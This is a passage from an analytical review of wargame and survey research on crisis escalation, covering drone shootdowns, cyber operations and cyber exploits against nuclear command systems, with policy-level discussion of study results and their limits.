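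All seven teams were prepared to shoot under some conditions, so the two groups differed less than in the shootdown game, where only one group chose strikes. Part of the difference was practical. A fighter pilot pointed out that warning shots have no effect on an aircraft with nobody inside to see them, and the CNAS players had the same difficulty when they tried to escort drones without knowing how to reach the operator. People can therefore fire on a drone sooner even if they don't want to be more aggressive. But in interviews afterwards, players who had faced the jet gave another reason. They said they would have shot a drone down much earlier, and one called doing so a "non-escalation".

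In the matching survey, 51% of officers would have shot down an intruding drone, and 10% would have shot down an intruding jet. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36% and 9%.

Among officers, 57% would bomb a missile site after the loss of a pilot, and 21% would after the loss of a drone. Multiplying these figures by the officers' percentages above gives about a 6% chance that a crewed intruder leads to a shootdown and then a strike, and about an 11% chance for a drone. For the public, both chances are between 2% and 3%. This calculation is crude because the intruder was armed and near a base, while the lost aircraft was unarmed and in international airspace, and because the groups of officers were small. Still, it suggests that the greater readiness to shoot down drones could cancel all the benefit of milder retaliation, even if no one sends more drones.

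### What drone incidents between states show

The case people cite most often is from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia denied losing an aircraft and did not visibly respond. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, hit a Turkish supply convoy, moved warships with air defences into the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory* calls the pair "a grim A-B test". The pair resembles an experiment, but the jet was also the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months, and Russia might have reacted more strongly to any second loss. The pair supports the idea of restrained retaliation but not that of amplified aggression, because Turkey fired on both aircraft.

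Iran and Pakistan fit the whole argument better. Lin-Greenberg notes that Iranian crewed aircraft rarely entered Pakistan's airspace, and that Pakistan had not shot them down when they did. After Iran built up a fleet of drones, it sent several across the border in 2017. That June, the Pakistani air force shot one down over Baluchistan, according to Defense News' *Pakistan's foreign ministry confirms downing of Iran drone* (2017), and the Iranian government made no public comment. Flights and shootdowns both increased, but Iran did not retaliate. However, relations and border security were changing at the same time, and two countries are a small sample.

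Iran's shootdown of the American Navy drone, a Global Hawk, on 20 June 2019 nearly led to air strikes, although the United States eventually responded with a cyber attack. President Trump wrote on Twitter the next day that he had called off strikes on three sites ten minutes before they were due, because the expected 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of a drone. The absence of a crew therefore helped to stop the strikes. An Iranian commander said that his forces had held their fire on a crewed American aircraft flying near the drone. If that is true, Iran chose its target much as Lin-Greenberg's players did.

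According to the US military, Russian jets dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, and one then struck its propeller, forcing the operators to bring it down in the water. The United States protested, published the video and kept flying in the region. This restraint fits the theory that states retaliate more mildly when they lose a drone, but it is unclear whether the Russian pilots would have dumped fuel on a crewed plane.

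Russia's war in Ukraine has since regularly brought drones into NATO countries. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) compares these incursions with one in September 2025, when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonia's airspace. NATO countries typically try to shoot the drones down, but NATO aircraft intercepted the jets without shooting at them. The contrast resembles the intruder game, although an attack drone may be about to explode, while a fighter jet can turn back.

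Romania fits this pattern less neatly. It put up with incursions for years before it began shooting drones down in July 2026 (ABC News, *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions*, 2026). An F-16 destroyed the first with a missile near the village of Padina, and President Nicușor Dan said the pilot could fire because nobody lived in the area (Xinhua, *Romania shoots down drone breaching airspace*, 2026). Lin-Greenberg's players thought mostly about the life of the pilot in the intruding aircraft, but a government shooting over its own territory also has to consider the people underneath. Romania shot down three drones in three days and then expelled a Russian diplomat (Weeks, *Romania Starts Shooting Down Stray Drones From Ukraine War*, 2026). Estonia had also expelled a Russian diplomat over the jets, although nobody shot at them.

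Some of these flights were accidents. French jets shot down a drone over Latvia in June 2026 that had entered the country because of Russian electronic warfare, according to Xinhua's *1st foreign drone downed in Latvia* (2026). Italian jets shot down another over Lithuania that September, according to ABC News' *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026). An accident doesn't show that a leader took a risk because they expected mild retaliation. But a war with many drones in the air produces more strays, and each one could cause accidental escalation, a risk the experiments leave out.

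The numbers needed for the invented table cannot be taken from the real cases. Russia tried to hide its loss in 2015, and any list of known incidents omits the losses that governments managed to hide, so it understates how frequent drone incidents are and overstates how often they escalate. The baseline risk of escalation for crewed aircraft is also uncertain. The Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American military aircraft outside combat zones during the Cold War. Lin-Greenberg writes that Washington generally refused to acknowledge the drones among them, but that in most cases it answered the loss of crewed aircraft with nothing stronger than diplomatic notes. Even in 1969, when North Korea killed 31 Americans in a reconnaissance plane, the United States mobilised a large force but did not strike. If crewed shootdowns seldom led to fighting, replacing crewed aircraft with drones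 removed less danger, and a smaller rise in incidents would cancel the gain.

### Frozen conflicts and drones that kill

The political scientist Jason Lyall is more pessimistic about drones than Lin-Greenberg. In Lin-Greenberg's summary of his view, cheap drones working alongside ordinary forces let a state threaten punishment at low cost, and so give it a reason to reopen a conflict that has been stuck for years. Azerbaijan and Armenia had been deadlocked over Nagorno-Karabakh since a 1994 ceasefire. In 2020 Azerbaijan attacked, used drones to destroy Armenian tanks and air defences, and regained much of the territory in six weeks of fighting that killed thousands of people. Schleusener cites that war as an example of how remote weapons give leaders more options while limiting their political risk. But the war was not mild, and it is difficult to count as a success for escalation control.

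Lin-Greenberg can reply that the theory concerns crises short of war, in which drones replace crewed aircraft, whereas Azerbaijan used them to help its army win a war. That is fair, but it narrows the theory considerably. Governments do not buy separate fleets for crises and wars, and a government that stays calm about losing a drone because drones are cheap may, for the same reason, decide that it can afford a war. No experiment has tested Lyall's argument. A test would have to give drones to some teams and not others, and let them decide whether to break a long ceasefire.

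The theory also depends on who dies, since using a drone protects the sender's crew but not the people it hits. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and within a week the United States had struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. By contrast, when a drone crashed beside the German embassy in Kyiv during a Russian attack in December 2026, Germany summoned the Russian ambassador, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* reported.

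Iran kept quiet when it lost a reconnaissance drone in 2017, but Pakistan retaliated when Iran attacked Baluchistan with missiles and drones in January 2024. Iran said it had hit militant bases, and Pakistan said that two children had died. Two days later Pakistan hit targets inside Iran with drones and rockets, and Iranian officials reported at least nine deaths. The two governments calmed the dispute within days. The exchange stopped short of war, but the use of drones did not lead Pakistan to treat the attack as less serious.

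## Do players treat cyber operations as escalation?

In most of the games, players launched cyberattacks late and rarely, even though a cyber operation, like a drone, lets a government act against a rival without putting its own people in danger. They treated their own cyberattacks as a step that might start a wider war, yet they seldom retaliated when the other side launched one. They were much less restrained when a cyberattack killed thousands of people.

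### Six games at the Naval War College

*What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* (Schneider, 2018) compares six strategic games run between 2011 and 2016 by the US Naval War College, where Schneider then taught. In each, 150 to 200 American officials and experts dealt with an international crisis. The games were free play, so players could use any instrument of government, from sanctions to bombers, in any order.

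The adversary, the severity of the crisis and the players varied between games, and the cyber part grew more elaborate as real institutions and capabilities developed. But players used cyber operations in much the same way throughout. In five of the six games, they launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put systems on nuclear alert than to launch a cyberattack, or even to spread information through a rival's networks. They repeatedly said they feared escalation, and some warned that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war".

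They did not judge the rival's cyberattacks the same way. The rival launched large ones in all six games, some with what Schneider calls "nuclear effects" in allied countries, and no American team responded. The organisers had told the players who was responsible, so doubt about the culprit cannot explain the lack of response. One player called cyber "different psychologically".

These two attitudes are difficult to reconcile. If a cyberattack is serious enough to risk nuclear war when your own side launches it, it should be hard to ignore when a rival does. Players may have overestimated how strongly a rival would react, in which case cyber operations are less dangerous than leaders think. But the games only show how Americans react, and a rival with weaker conventional forces may have less reason to stay calm.

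In the sixth game, the leader of the American team took a very different approach, launching early cyberattacks on domestic and military targets and then a large conventional offensive. The leader hoped to escalate so far that the rival would give up. In a game of this size, one leader can have more influence than over a hundred advisers, and Schneider concludes that leaders' personalities matter a great deal.

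Schneider's study compares games over time and is not an experiment. It did not randomly assign players to different versions of a crisis, and no group faced the same crisis with a missile strike in place of the cyberattack. Because players showed restraint against several adversaries, in both mild and severe crises, one adversary's strength or one group of players is unlikely to explain the result. Something that all six games shared still could. For example, all the players were American, and their side had the strongest conventional forces in the world.

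### Replacing force or accompanying it

Whether cyber operations calm a crisis depends partly on what they replace. A government might hack a missile site instead of bombing it, or hack it to make the bombing easier. It might also use cyber operations for something bombs cannot do, such as shaping what people in another country believe. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2022), in *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang*, looked for all three uses in a crisis game that more than 500 people played over two years.

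Cyber operations had little influence on how violent the crises became, although players paid more attention to them as the series of wargames went on. Before war broke out, teams mainly used cyber operations alongside diplomacy to shape the story of the crisis. Once the fighting had escalated, they used them to support military operations.

The data probably come from a series of wargames that the Naval War College and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran between 2017 and 2020. According to the Hoover Institution's *International Crisis Stability War Game* record, teams of three to five made two moves in a one-sided game with no adjudicator. The organisers varied the cyber threat to nuclear command systems but did not compare teams that had cyber operations with teams that had none. If this is the series, the finding about violence rests on what teams wrote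 in their plans and leaves out how a rival would have reacted.

*What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) reports a survey experiment that compared responses to a crisis with and without a cyber incident. Between December 2018 and January 2019, the pollster YouGov surveyed 1,000 adults in each of three countries: the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised Green, an invented nuclear power in a territorial dispute with its rival Purple. Half of them read that the crisis involved a cyber incident. Within each half, only some could choose cyber responses. Respondents said whether Green should de-escalate, respond in proportion or escalate. Adding up the published counts for the three countries gives these results.

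| | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis involved a cyber incident | 45.6% | 43.9% | 10.5% |
| Crisis involved no cyber incident | 45.9% | 43.9% | 10.3% |
| Cyber responses available | 46.0% | 43.5% | 10.4% |
| No cyber responses available | 45.4% | 44.3% | 10.3% |

Neither the cyber incident nor the cyber options made any visible difference to whether people wanted to escalate. Nationality mattered much more. Among Russians, 15.8% wanted to escalate, compared with 9.9% of Americans and 5.5% of Israelis. This is good evidence against the fear that cyber operations are inherently escalatory, at least among the public. It gives little support to Jensen and Valeriano's further claim that they offer an "offramp" from a crisis, because people given cyber options were no more likely to want to de-escalate.

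The case that cyber operations offer an offramp rests on what people chose within each category of response. Among those who wanted a proportionate response, 37% chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options and 24% when they did. Some may have substituted cyber operations for force, but a longer list of options may also draw some people away from every item on it. The share choosing targeted sanctions fell by about as much, and the share choosing private diplomatic warnings fell from 66% to 57%. The most popular cyber option was also defensive, with 56% choosing to strengthen their own networks.

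*How Cyber Operations Can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) supports substitution more strongly. Its wargames, between two equally powerful rivals, randomly varied both the cyber trigger and the cyber responses available. Players without cyber responses took more escalatory conventional action, whatever had set off the crisis. This contradicts the "fizzle" study, in which cyber operations mostly accompanied other measures. Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement. A player choosing from a list can easily swap a conventional option for a cyber one, while a team writing its own plan can add a cyber operation to everything else it wants to do.

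Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, rejects the claim that cyber operations offer an offramp from a crisis. The Institute for Defense Analyses version of the essay calls such claims extrapolations, because the research was not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis. A respondent who picks a cyber option because it seems mild shows how that option looks to the side using it. The rival may see it differently, since states have no settled understanding of which cyber operations are acceptable in a crisis, and this makes inadvertent escalation more likely.

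Fischerkeller also expects accidental escalation. Malware meant for one military base's power supply could spread to the regional grid, and a government that might accept this as an accident in calmer times would be more suspicious during a crisis. These are arguments rather than findings, but they concern the opponent's reaction, which the surveys did not measure.

### The same damage by different means

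In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider told members of the American public that an attack had hit an American power plant by cyber, conventional or nuclear means. People were less willing to support retaliation with force after the cyberattack, even when they thought the damage was comparable. Their responses did not fit one common view, that a government should judge an attack by its effects and treat a power station destroyed by malware the same as one destroyed by a missile.

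A firebreak is a gap on the escalation ladder that people hesitate to cross, such as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. Kreps and Schneider's survey result suggests that there is also one between cyber operations and physical force. Players in the Naval War College games similarly stayed calm when the rival attacked their networks. The survey respondents did not have senior officers around the table or a war already under way, so the agreement is some evidence that the players' calm was not just a result of the games' setting.

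According to Fischerkeller, respondents in the experiment who could escalate by the same means as the attacker were far more reluctant to do so when the means were cyber. Fischerkeller takes this as a sign that people see cyber options as different in kind, which fits the fear of escalation that Schneider's players expressed. But some respondents may have turned down a cyber response because they doubted it would work, and it is hard to separate the two reasons with a questionnaire.

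### Can threats deter a cyberattack?

If players treat cyberattacks less seriously than physical ones, they might also pay less attention to threats meant to prevent cyberattacks. Booth and Reddie (2026) tested this in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, using 394 games of Tantalus with 1,090 players in total. In each turn, players choose an action and then receive any threats from other players. If a threat concerns the action they have chosen, they can change their minds before carrying it out. This lets the researchers see when deterrence works. Historians can almost never do this, because a government that did not attack may never have planned to.

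After a threat, players were as likely to drop a planned cyber operation as a planned conventional attack. Threats of cyber retaliation changed fewer plans than nuclear threats did. Players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyber operation than when they faced a physical attack. Booth and Reddie think players had resigned themselves to being hacked, and conclude that states are neglecting an effective way to deter cyber operations.

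That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data. Players chose when to threaten, and the few who did so over a cyber operation may have had the most at stake or the most credible threats. If players threatened more often, threats might work less well on average. A player whose threat fails must also carry it out or back down, so making more threats could lead to more escalation even if most succeed. The Tantalus players may therefore have been partly right to stay silent.

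### When the cyberattack kills people

The experiments above mostly concern attacks that damage things. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das varied the consequences of a cyberattack and how certain it was who was behind it. Americans were much more likely to support retaliatory air strikes when the attack had killed Americans than when it had done only economic damage. Agreement between the two main parties about who was responsible had a smaller effect, but it raised support for a wider range of responses.

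*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three games in which officials and experts faced similar choices. CSIS, the think tank that also ran the AI games, organised them to see how American leaders would answer a deadly cyberattack. Each player took a cabinet-level role, such as secretary of defence, in a mock meeting of the president's senior advisers. At the end, the organisers asked everyone whether the United States was at war.

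| Attacker | Target | Deaths | How sure players could be | "At war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power grid in winter | A handful, indirect | Private firms disagreed, and the intelligence agencies had reached no view | 6 of 10 |
| China | Chicago's water supply | Tens | Low confidence | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High confidence | 8 of 9 |

In the Iran game, players called for military strikes almost at once. Some wanted to attack nuclear sites and the leadership of the Revolutionary Guard, and one wanted regime change. In the Russia game, a majority also said the country was at war, but they discussed much milder steps, such as sending troops to Poland, moving an aircraft carrier or going after Russian mercenaries in Africa. One player opposed even moving forces, in case Russia misread it. Whether officials call something a war is therefore a poor predictor of how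 they will respond.

The three games differed in the number of deaths, the certainty about the attacker and the attacker's strength. Iran was the weakest opponent, killed the most people, and was the only one the intelligence agencies had identified with confidence. Harding and colleagues say they cannot separate these causes, and propose 30 to 40 more games that change one factor at a time. The China result is even harder to interpret because China was also blockading Taiwan and disrupting American military communications. Players thought that no single act meant war, but that the three together did.

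Even so, players' restraint had limits. All three CSIS groups agreed that the United States had to retaliate at least by cyber means, whereas no team at the Naval War College had responded to cyberattacks at all. The attacks in the CSIS game hit Americans at home, which may explain the difference. The CSIS organisers had also called a meeting about the attack, and people at such a meeting will feel they should propose something.

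Players still found deaths from a cyberattack hard to judge. In the Russia game, the player acting as treasury secretary dismissed the deaths as indirect because they happened when hospitals lost power. Harding and colleagues assume that a bomb killing a dozen people in Chicago would clearly count as an act of war. No group played that version, but the assumption fits Kreps and Schneider's survey.

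Intent mattered less to players than the organisers had expected. In the China game, the player acting as head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, suggested that the hackers might only have wanted to make people ill. The chief of staff answered that anyone who puts lye in drinking water knows that people will die. A cyberattack that spreads further than planned and kills people could therefore cause accidental escalation, because a victim who cares only about results may not excuse deaths the attacker didn't intend.

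### Why players hold back

In *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, Healey and Singh (2025) still call whether cyber capabilities are escalatory one of the most debated questions in the field. The debate continues partly because several explanations of players' restraint fit the same results but lead to different predictions.

Perhaps cyber operations are poor weapons. Their effects are uncertain, and they are hard to keep ready because the target network keeps changing. In the Russia game, the experts said they had nothing to use against Russian infrastructure that day and would need weeks to prepare, which frustrated the others. Secrecy is a drawback too. One CSIS player argued that Americans would want a response they could see, and nobody would know about a covert one.

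Weak and hidden effects can also explain why victims stay calm. In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider suggests that the time it takes to find out what has failed, and whether anyone meant it to, distances victims emotionally from the attack. If so, restraint should fade once the damage is obvious and deadly and the attacker is known, as it did in the Iran game. Better tools could also weaken restraint.

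Another explanation is that players do not understand cyber operations. Schneider's 2018 article raises the possibility that American officials had come to think of them as a kind of nuclear weapon, because the command in charge of nuclear forces had also overseen cyber forces. If misunderstanding is the cause, training would make players less afraid to use them. But Schneider says in the interview that cyber experts handle crises much as other players do, and differ mainly in the detail of their plans, for example by calling up the National Guard to help defend networks at home. Expertise was not randomly assigned, but this similarity is evidence against ignorance as the main cause. The CSIS games suggest that ignorance can instead make players more willing to use cyber weapons, since non-experts were the ones who expected such a weapon to be ready for use.

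Supporters of the offramp idea see cyber operations as a way for a government to respond without killing anyone. Their best real example is the American cyber attack on Iran in 2019, after Iran shot down a Navy drone. The Naval War College games fit this idea poorly, because players with the full range of options hardly ever used cyber operations early, when an offramp would have been most useful.

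Healey and Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that the effect of cyber operations on escalation depends on the political situation. In relatively peaceful times, cyber operations can release pressure. They can also spark a crisis, and when war seems close, the advantage of surprise gives each side a reason to use them first. A survey about a new dispute and a game about an approaching war could therefore give opposite answers and both be right.

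### Are cyber wargames badly designed?

These findings assume that the games represent cyber operations well enough for players' choices to be informative. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of Obfuscation*, doubt that many do. They point out that designers of cyber games, unlike designers of naval games, cannot assume that the environment will behave as it did last time. When the Naval War College repeated its 2017 critical infrastructure game in 2019, the financial sector had moved rapidly to cloud computing, and the protocols, the organisations involved and the ways they shared information had also changed.

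Cyber wargames also lack good data. A naval game can draw on tables of missile ranges and hit probabilities, but no agreed table exists for malware, because companies, intelligence agencies and hackers each hold part of the knowledge and have reasons to keep it to themselves. Adjudicators may therefore have to make up effects during the game. Players arrive with different vocabularies, and few have an overview of the field. If the scenario presents cyberspace as a place for spying, they may never think of sabotage. If it mentions little besides cyberspace, they may use cyber operations only because the game seems to be about them.

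Kollars and Schechter recommend simple approximations, such as cards that describe what a cyber tool does, and openness about how adjudicators decide the results. The best defence of the experiments is that many of them do not need the missing data. A one-sided game without an adjudicator records what a team decides to do, so nobody has to work out whether the malware would have succeeded. Real leaders would not have reliable data on the effects of cyber tools either, so the players' uncertainty may be realistic. In Schneider's comparison, the Naval War College changed how it represented cyber operations over six years while players' behaviour stayed much the same, so a single crude set of rules probably did not produce that behaviour.

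This reply is weaker for Tantalus, where the rules fix what each action does, and for surveys with a set menu of responses, where the researchers decide in advance which cyber option counts as mild.

It also leaves out the danger that a state will find an intruder in its networks during a crisis and mistake spying for preparation for an attack. Buchanan and Cunningham consider this danger in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020). The two activities can look alike from the inside, and a government that expects an attack may strike first. The studies they review find little connection between cyberattacks and escalation, but most of those studies concern attacks that have already happened. A wargame testing this danger would need one team to discover the other's intrusion and decide what it was for while the other team was still playing.

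## Do cyber weapons against nuclear command systems make players more willing to use nuclear weapons?

Cyber weapons against nuclear command systems made players more willing to use nuclear weapons in the International Crisis Wargame, the main experiment on the question, though few teams used them. In the more serious of its two scenarios, eight or nine of 97 teams chose a nuclear attack, and all of them had a cyber weapon that could stop the rival from launching its missiles. Teams that were vulnerable to such a weapon but did not have one never struck first. Some vulnerable teams, however, gave lower commanders or machines the authority to launch.

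These cyber weapons target nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order nuclear use. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, NC3 has to meet an "always-never" standard: the weapons must always be ready when a legitimate leader gives the order, and nobody must ever be able to fire them by accident or without authority. Hackers who cut the link between a leader and the missiles stop legitimate orders from getting through, and a government that protects itself by loosening its control over the missiles weakens the safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use.

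Military planners have reasons to want cyber weapons that could disable missiles before launch, since this would leave missile defences with fewer missiles to intercept. The American admiral Archer Macy argues in the Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* that missile defence cannot depend on shooting down everything an enemy fires: "We cannot simply play catch." But disabling missiles before launch also mixes defence with preparation for a first strike, which worries other nuclear-armed states.

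### Fear, caution or overconfidence

Schneider and colleagues designed the game to test three hypotheses: that fear leads to pre-emption, uncertainty leads to restraint, and misplaced certainty leads to aggression. Ashton Carter, who later became US defence secretary, warned in 1987 that the superpowers might fear for their command systems so much that they would "take seriously the need to strike first". If Carter was right, teams with a weakness in their own NC3 should be the quickest to use nuclear weapons or put them on alert.

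If uncertainty makes leaders cautious instead, the same teams should be the slowest, and they should also hesitate to attack the rival's NC3.

If the danger is misplaced certainty, holding a cyber weapon should matter more than being vulnerable to one. Teams that believe they can disable the rival's missiles should be the most likely to use nuclear weapons and to plan counterforce attacks, which destroy or disable the rival's nuclear forces. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay add that a cyber exploit may stop working at any time, so its owner is tempted to act with other forces before it does.

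### Two equal states and four sets of cards

Between May 2018 and May 2020, 580 people played the game in 115 teams. Sessions took place at the US Naval War College, Stanford, MIT, Sandia (an American nuclear weapons laboratory) and elsewhere, including Norway, Argentina and Thailand. The last session was online. The players ranged from students to a former head of state. About 71% were American, and roughly one in six had nuclear expertise. The "fizzle" study of cyber operations draws on the same game.

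Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had an equally strong economy and armed forces, and both countries could launch nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. In the first, milder scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many people share Other State's ethnicity. Other State declares the region its own and says it will defend it by any means, including nuclear ones. In the second, more serious scenario, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers the "preemptive use of nuclear weapons". The organisers told the teams that their actions in the first scenario did not affect the second.

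The organisers varied two cards. One told a team whether it had an exploit that gave it access to Other State's NC3. The exploit was highly likely to work and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. It was fairly covert, though investigators might eventually identify the culprit, and nobody knew how long the access would last. The other card told a team whether Other State had the same kind of access to Our State's NC3, with no clear way to fix the weakness. Some teams had both the exploit and the vulnerability, some had only one, and the control group had neither.

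Each team then wrote a plan in its own words and ticked its chosen actions on a list of sixteen, from diplomacy to nuclear attack. Players also answered a survey individually after each scenario. The game was one-sided, so nobody played Other State.

### Eight or nine nuclear attacks

In the milder scenario, no team used nuclear weapons. Most relied on diplomacy and sanctions, mobilised troops and fortified their defences, but a third put their nuclear forces on alert, which makes them ready to fire sooner. The early sessions ended after this scenario, so only 97 teams played the more serious one. Of these, 85% planned air attacks, 81% went on nuclear alert and 9% chose a nuclear attack.

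Schneider and colleagues give most results by group as percentages. The table converts them into whole teams.

| What the team had | Milder scenario: teams | On nuclear alert | Graver scenario: teams | Chose nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 27 | 11 | 24 | 5 |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 30 | 11 | 26 | 3 |
| Vulnerability only | 30 | 8 | 23 | 0 |
| Neither | 28 | 8 | 24 | 0 |

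Twenty-one percent of the exploit-only teams chose a nuclear attack, as did 11% of those with both. These percentages correspond to eight teams, although the overall figure of 9% implies nine. If the cards had made no difference and eight of the 97 teams would have chosen a nuclear attack anyway, there would be only about a 0.4% chance that all eight held an exploit. This is much stronger evidence than Lin-Greenberg could get from seven teams.

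The organisers did not spread the cards evenly over the sessions, which could have skewed the result. At MIT and in the largest Naval War College session to play the graver scenario, only nine of 27 teams had an exploit, and none of the 27 chose a nuclear attack. Those players may simply have been more cautious, but if each team is compared only with others in its own session, the chance of such a pattern is still below 1%.

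The evidence from finer comparisons is much weaker. Five of the 24 exploit-only teams chose a nuclear attack, against three of the 26 teams that had both an exploit and a vulnerability. If the vulnerability made no difference, the exploit-only teams would still account for five or more of the eight attacks about 30% of the time. We therefore can't conclude from the game that being vulnerable cancels part of the exploit's effect. In the milder scenario, 22 of the 57 teams with an exploit went on alert, about 40%, against 28% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. In the graver scenario, almost 90% of the teams with an exploit went on alert, compared with about three quarters of the rest. The vulnerability-only teams went on alert least often.

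Six of the 48 teams with a nuclear specialist chose a nuclear attack, compared with three of the 49 teams without one. Some teams that ticked "nuclear attack" may not have intended to launch immediately, because the plans included many conditions. One exploit-only team wanted to attack Other State's NC3, give it three hours to withdraw, and threaten a nuclear attack if it refused.

Most players still wanted to avoid nuclear war, and one called firing the weapons "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". Another wrote of being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" after pushing for a nuclear attack. Groups restrained their most aggressive members in this game, as they had in the shootdown game.

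### Why the exploit made teams bolder

Players attacked the rival's nuclear command system far more readily than their general caution about cyber operations would suggest. In the milder scenario, about 12 of the 27 teams that had an exploit but were not vulnerable themselves used it. Teams that were also vulnerable attacked at about half that rate, and 23% of their players said their own vulnerability had limited their use of cyber operations. This restraint disappeared in the graver scenario, where 24 of 26 vulnerable teams used the exploit, as did about 20 of the 24 teams that were not vulnerable. Some players said they felt they had to use it because their own system might already be compromised.

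The most common reason players gave for using the exploit was a "desire to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack". Many also called it a "less escalatory option", because it was covert and might never be traced to them. Some teams listed it beside special forces raids, which they seemed to regard as similarly discreet. The minority that held back mostly wanted to save the exploit for later or feared that Other State would respond with nuclear weapons.

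In the graver scenario, 43 teams described a plan to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber attack, 19 combined it with physical attacks, and four planned only physical attacks. One team planned to shut down the command system, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the cyber exploit encouraged such campaigns. The counts alone don't establish this, because a team that had already decided to disarm its rival would naturally add the cyber attack to its plan. Comparing the groups gives better evidence, because the organisers assigned the exploits at random. Teams with only the exploit were more likely to choose air or naval strikes on nuclear forces.

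It is less clear whether the players were overconfident. Their card told them that the exploit had a high probability of success and would stop Other State from launching, so a team that believed this was doing what the organisers asked. Schneider and colleagues reply that the vulnerability card used the same hedged wording, yet players took the exploit more seriously than the vulnerability. Many vulnerable teams planned to patch the weakness, although the card gave them no way to do so. But the exploit card stated the probability of success as a fact, while the vulnerability card reported an intelligence finding about what Other State believed, so players had some reason to trust the exploit card more.

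Better evidence comes from teams that had no exploit. A little over 30% of them, about 15 of 47, included an attack on Other State's NC3 in the more serious scenario, although their card said they had no access to it. Many made it central to their plan. These teams already believed such an attack would work. The form may have encouraged them, though, since "cyber attack on nuclear C3" was one of the sixteen actions every team could tick, and a hurried player might take its listing to mean it was available. Leaving that box off the form for teams without an exploit would show how many still thought of it.

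### Handing over the decision to launch

Many vulnerable teams also responded to their weakness by choosing predelegation or automated launch. Players came up with these options unprompted, since neither was on the list of sixteen actions. Because Schneider and colleagues do not say how many teams chose them, it is impossible to tell how much more common this was among vulnerable teams than among the rest.

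One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability predelegated nuclear launch authority in the milder scenario, before any invasion. Its commanders were to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and the team planned to tell Other State this. A team with only a vulnerability wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders", under which retaliation goes ahead even if leaders can no longer order it. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

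If a rival is tempted to attack because it is confident in a cyber exploit, a government can remove the temptation by making the exploit useless. A rival has less reason to cut a leader's link to the missiles if it knows that doing so won't stop a launch. Several teams meant their announcements to deter attacks in this way.

The teams' plans become dangerous when combined. In the graver scenario, about 44 of the 50 teams with an exploit used it, many believing it was a discreet and fairly mild step. That step would start a nuclear war if the rival had ordered commanders to fire after a successful attack on NC3. Predelegation could also lead to accidental escalation, because a commander who lost contact with the capital would have to judge whether the cause was sabotage or a broken relay. The same players in the same game made both kinds of plan, but each team played alone, so the plans were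 never played against each other.

### A weapon that works and a rival who never answers

Schneider and colleagues made the exploit nearly perfect. Earlier research had found that cyber operations seldom change behaviour, so they reasoned that if even an extreme weapon made no difference, weaker ones would not either. But the exploit did change behaviour, and the game cannot show whether weaker ones would too. States are unlikely to possess a nearly perfect exploit, which the researchers say could exist only against a highly centralised command system with very few backups. How quickly the effect shrinks as the exploit becomes less reliable is untested, and they suggest varying its reliability in future games.

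The two states in the game were also equal, so the exploit was unusually important as the only advantage either side could have. Players who thought it tipped the balance of power were right. Between unequal states, the same weapon might matter less to the stronger side, which has other ways to win, and more to the weaker one. The survey asked players what they would have done against a stronger or weaker rival, and in each case at least 40% thought they would have used cyber operations more. These answers are weak evidence because both the question and the crisis were hypothetical, but they don't suggest that equality made cyber operations attractive.

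A one-move game without an opponent could encourage players to do everything at once, since there is no later round to save anything for. Schneider and colleagues shared this concern, but note that many plans contained conditions ("if Other State does this, we will do that") and that teams reserved the exploit for later use. This suggests that players expected the crisis to continue, but the game still had no rival who could react. Conventional strikes on nuclear forces might lead the rival to launch before it loses them, which would be inadvertent escalation if the attackers had meant only to protect themselves. The table includes only nuclear attacks that players ordered, not any that their plans would have provoked.

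### Does vulnerability still invite a first strike?

Many scholars still expect cyber weapons against nuclear command systems to make states more willing to use nuclear weapons. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) reviews this literature, which includes work by Bruce Blair, Andrew Futter, David Gompert and Martin Libicki. They think a small nuclear power facing a much stronger enemy is the most likely to launch first. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law allows a nuclear strike if leaders judge that a fatal attack on important targets is on the horizon. A modest doubt about whether its orders would get through might be enough to prompt a launch.

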